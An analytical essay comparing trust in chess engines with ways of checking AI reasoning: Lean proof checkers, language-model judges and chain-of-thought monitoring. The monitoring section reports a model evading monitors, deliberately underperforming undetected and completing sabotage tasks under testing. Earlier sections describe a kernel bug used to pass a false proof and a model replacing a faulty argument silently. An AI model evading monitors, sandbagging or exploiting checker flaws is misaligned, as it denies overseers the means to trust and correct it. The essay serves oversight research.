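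Base rates matter here as they do in cheating cases. In February 2026 a group of 11 mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the AI systems the group had tried confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. If a checker accepted both correct proofs and caught 90 per cent of the eight wrong ones, it would accept 2.8 proofs on average, 0.8 of them wrong. Almost three in ten accepted proofs would therefore be wrong.

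### The conditions behind deserved trust

Engines earned their reputation under unusually good conditions. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a definite result, so people who disagree about a move still agree on what is legal and what counts as winning. Much AI reasoning has neither fixed rules nor a definite result. A model's advice on a tax law can be good by one standard and bad by another, and its effects may take years to appear. Computer code is in between, because a test gives a definite result, but only for the situations somebody thought to test.

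A player who doubts an engine can also play on from the position and see what happens, and a mistake does no harm. Some AI advice can be tried out just as safely. But trying an AI's proposed change to a power grid could cause harm, so the proposal has to be checked first.

Users can compare several engines, though these are not fully independent. The code of the leading programs is public, so outsiders could run KataGo as often as they liked and find its weakness, even though the programs' neural networks are hard to understand. Companies usually keep the inner workings of their best language models private.

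Training rewards an engine for winning games or predicting their results, whatever its user believes, so it doesn't encourage deception. But developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers for seeming right as well as for being right.

The table applies these conditions to three ways of checking AI reasoning: a program that verifies formal proofs, a language model that grades another model's answer, and a monitor (a person or program) that reads the reasoning a model writes down.

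| Condition | Formal proof checker | Language model as judge | Reading a model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Only for some questions | No |
| Definite result | Yes | Usually an opinion | Usually an opinion |
| Can test the verdict | Yes, by checking again with another program | Sometimes, for example by running code | Partly, by comparing the text with the model's actions |
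| Independent checkers | Several | Many, but they share mistakes | Several, but all read the same text |
| Open code | Yes | Seldom for the best models | Seldom for the best models |
| No interest in deceiving | Yes | Depends on training | The suspect writes the evidence |

### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel resembles a tablebase more than an engine because it doesn't estimate anything. de Moura (2025), who created Lean, points out that users needn't trust the kernel, since they can export a proof and check it with a program written by someone else or by themselves.

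*Automation and Validation* (Cook, 2025) argues that such programs can be relied on because a proof checker will reject a wrong proof written by an AI system. Cook admits that a checker can have bugs but considers them unlikely in a kernel that experts have spent hundreds of person-years on. But in the summer of 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The refutation exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and passed both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts.

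*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the false proof got through because of two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in a week-old copy of Nanoda. The developers fixed the kernel an hour after they received the report. Ordinary users were unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by accident, because Lean normally catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. But an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might find a way past that check. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that systems trained by trial and error "will exploit every shortcut".

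Lean's developers can test for such faults in a way that nobody can for most AI reasoning. The Lean Kernel Arena runs rival checkers on a public collection of valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept. According to the Arena, one checker, lean4lean, derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, covering 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

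A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that have no Lean proof.

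If the company publishes a Lean proof, outsiders can check the result without knowing how the model found it. Later in October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical basis of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Other mathematicians can't test the claim until the proof is public.

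### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

A program can verify a formal proof without showing that the accompanying paper is right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a paper and a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two differ. In one step, OpenAI's paper claims that a bound on four extra derivatives of a function is enough, while the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the two reach different bounds by different methods.

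To show how this happens, the researchers gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to put the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but the written proof was wrong. A model that keeps revising until Lean accepts has a strong incentive to replace a faulty argument instead of reporting it.

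Hindustan Times reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem despite the mismatch, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so two experts can still compare one paper with one Lean proof, though the researchers found even this slow and delicate.

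Someone also has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Lean's reference manual points out that Comparator, a tool that checks whether a submitted proof establishes the requested statement, is useful only if that statement is correct. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August, with ten results in 249 pages. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proofs in such a document but still has to read the formal statements and the definitions they use.

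A correct proof may still teach people very little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but found it very hard to extract any understanding from its 166 pages. Chess players have the same trouble with a tablebase, which can prove that a move wins without giving any reason that would help in another position.

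### Language models as judges

Most AI answers can't be translated into Lean, so developers often use a second language model to grade them. The second model can process almost any text, but it can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Some of the agreement may have a harmless explanation, such as one wrong option being especially tempting. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

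Such similarities also affect grading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. The models in both studies are now old, but both studies found more similar mistakes among more capable models, so newer ones may well have the same problem.

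Suppose three judges each accept a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept it 0.8 per cent of the time. If an answer that fools one judge has a 60 per cent chance of fooling each of the others, all three will accept it 7.2 per cent of the time, nine times as often. Adding a fourth judge of the same kind would help much less than adding an independent one.

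A judge is more useful when it points to an error that others can confirm. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to look for discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes step that worried them. In under three and a half minutes, it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives and gave the page of the paper and the lines of Lean code. The researchers could check these, much as a weak chess player can check a refutation that leaves only one legal reply. If Astra had found nothing, they would have learned much less, because it might have missed the problem.

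### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs that a model is planning to cheat on a task or get around a restriction. They therefore mainly want to know what the model is trying to do, and a model with bad intentions can still give a correct answer.

A chain of thought resembles an engine's principal variation because both show steps leading to a verdict. But Stockfish's evaluation comes from the position at the end of its line, so anyone who refutes the line also shows that the evaluation was wrong. A language model, however, may reach its answer through internal calculations that never appear in the text.

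This kind of monitoring became less reliable with Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

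In most of these tests, people told Astra to evade the monitors, so the results show what it can do rather than what it normally does. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and considers it better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That figure is hard to interpret if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 45 per cent of Astra's. Astra would then get half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. OpenAI has other evidence for better alignment, including a new set of tests, but it also concludes that it needs to audit models using more than the chain of thought.

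Several OpenAI researchers had anticipated this weakness in a 2025 paper they co-wrote, which called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Outside experts also worried about Astra's reported use of looped transformers, networks that pass their internal data through the same layers several times and can therefore do more work without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on a common standard for monitorability. By contrast, chess players can keep using an older Stockfish if they don't like a new version, and nothing in the rules of chess will make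 it harder to check.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding the factors of 8,051. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many other fields too, including research. If so, people could supervise systems that do better work than they can. He gives the example of sport and games, where spectators can often tell who is winning without being able to play nearly as well.

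Go is an awkward case for the claim that verification is easier than generation, because amateurs often can't tell who is ahead until a game is nearly over. John Wentworth rejected the claim as a general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). In computer science, for example, a beginner can write a program that never stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. A report can also be easier to write than to check, because its author can invent a figure in a second that a reader may need a day to disprove.

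Leike's side can reasonably reply that users could accept only answers in a form that is easy to check, such as a program with a proof that it stops. Chess players can check a checkmate in three moves found by an engine by following every defence to the end, but they can't check an evaluation of +0.30 this way because no short argument supports it.

The policy works only if people will give up a lot of answers. If OpenAI had held back every main result without a Lean proof in October, it would have held back 58 per cent of them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should at least have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

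Even in mathematics, then, checking is easy mainly after someone has formalised the proof. When OpenAI published its attempts at the First Proof problems in February, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts later found a mistake in one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about. AI systems may make formalising quick, since OpenAI says that formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Quicker formalising wouldn't help with a claim that nobody knows how to state formally, such as that a plan is wise or a model is honest.

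### Narrow programs and general systems

A more basic objection is that chess and Go programs do one thing in a small, closed world, so their record is weak evidence about systems that write, plan and act outside it. Stockfish can't flatter its user or recognise that somebody is testing it. A company that trusts the wrong AI checker could also lose far more than a player who loses a game by wrongly trusting Stockfish.

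Stockfish's reliability is weak evidence that a general checker will be reliable, because chess has exact rules and clear results that a general checker may lack. This difference does less to weaken the evidence from engines' failures. KataGo also had exact rules and a clear result for every game, and it still lost to the ring attack. Developers of a checker without those advantages have little reason to expect fewer weaknesses.

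Broad training may well help general systems against known weaknesses. KataGo learned only from games against itself, whereas a language model can read an explanation of the ring attack or of why a fortress holds. But nobody could have written an explanation of the ring attack before Wang and colleagues' adversary found it.

The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* points out that Stockfish wins despite misjudging fortresses, which are rare in normal games. A checker has to meet a stricter standard than a player, because if developers train an AI system to satisfy a checker with an equally rare weakness, the training will favour whatever gets past the checker, and the cases it misjudges may become common.
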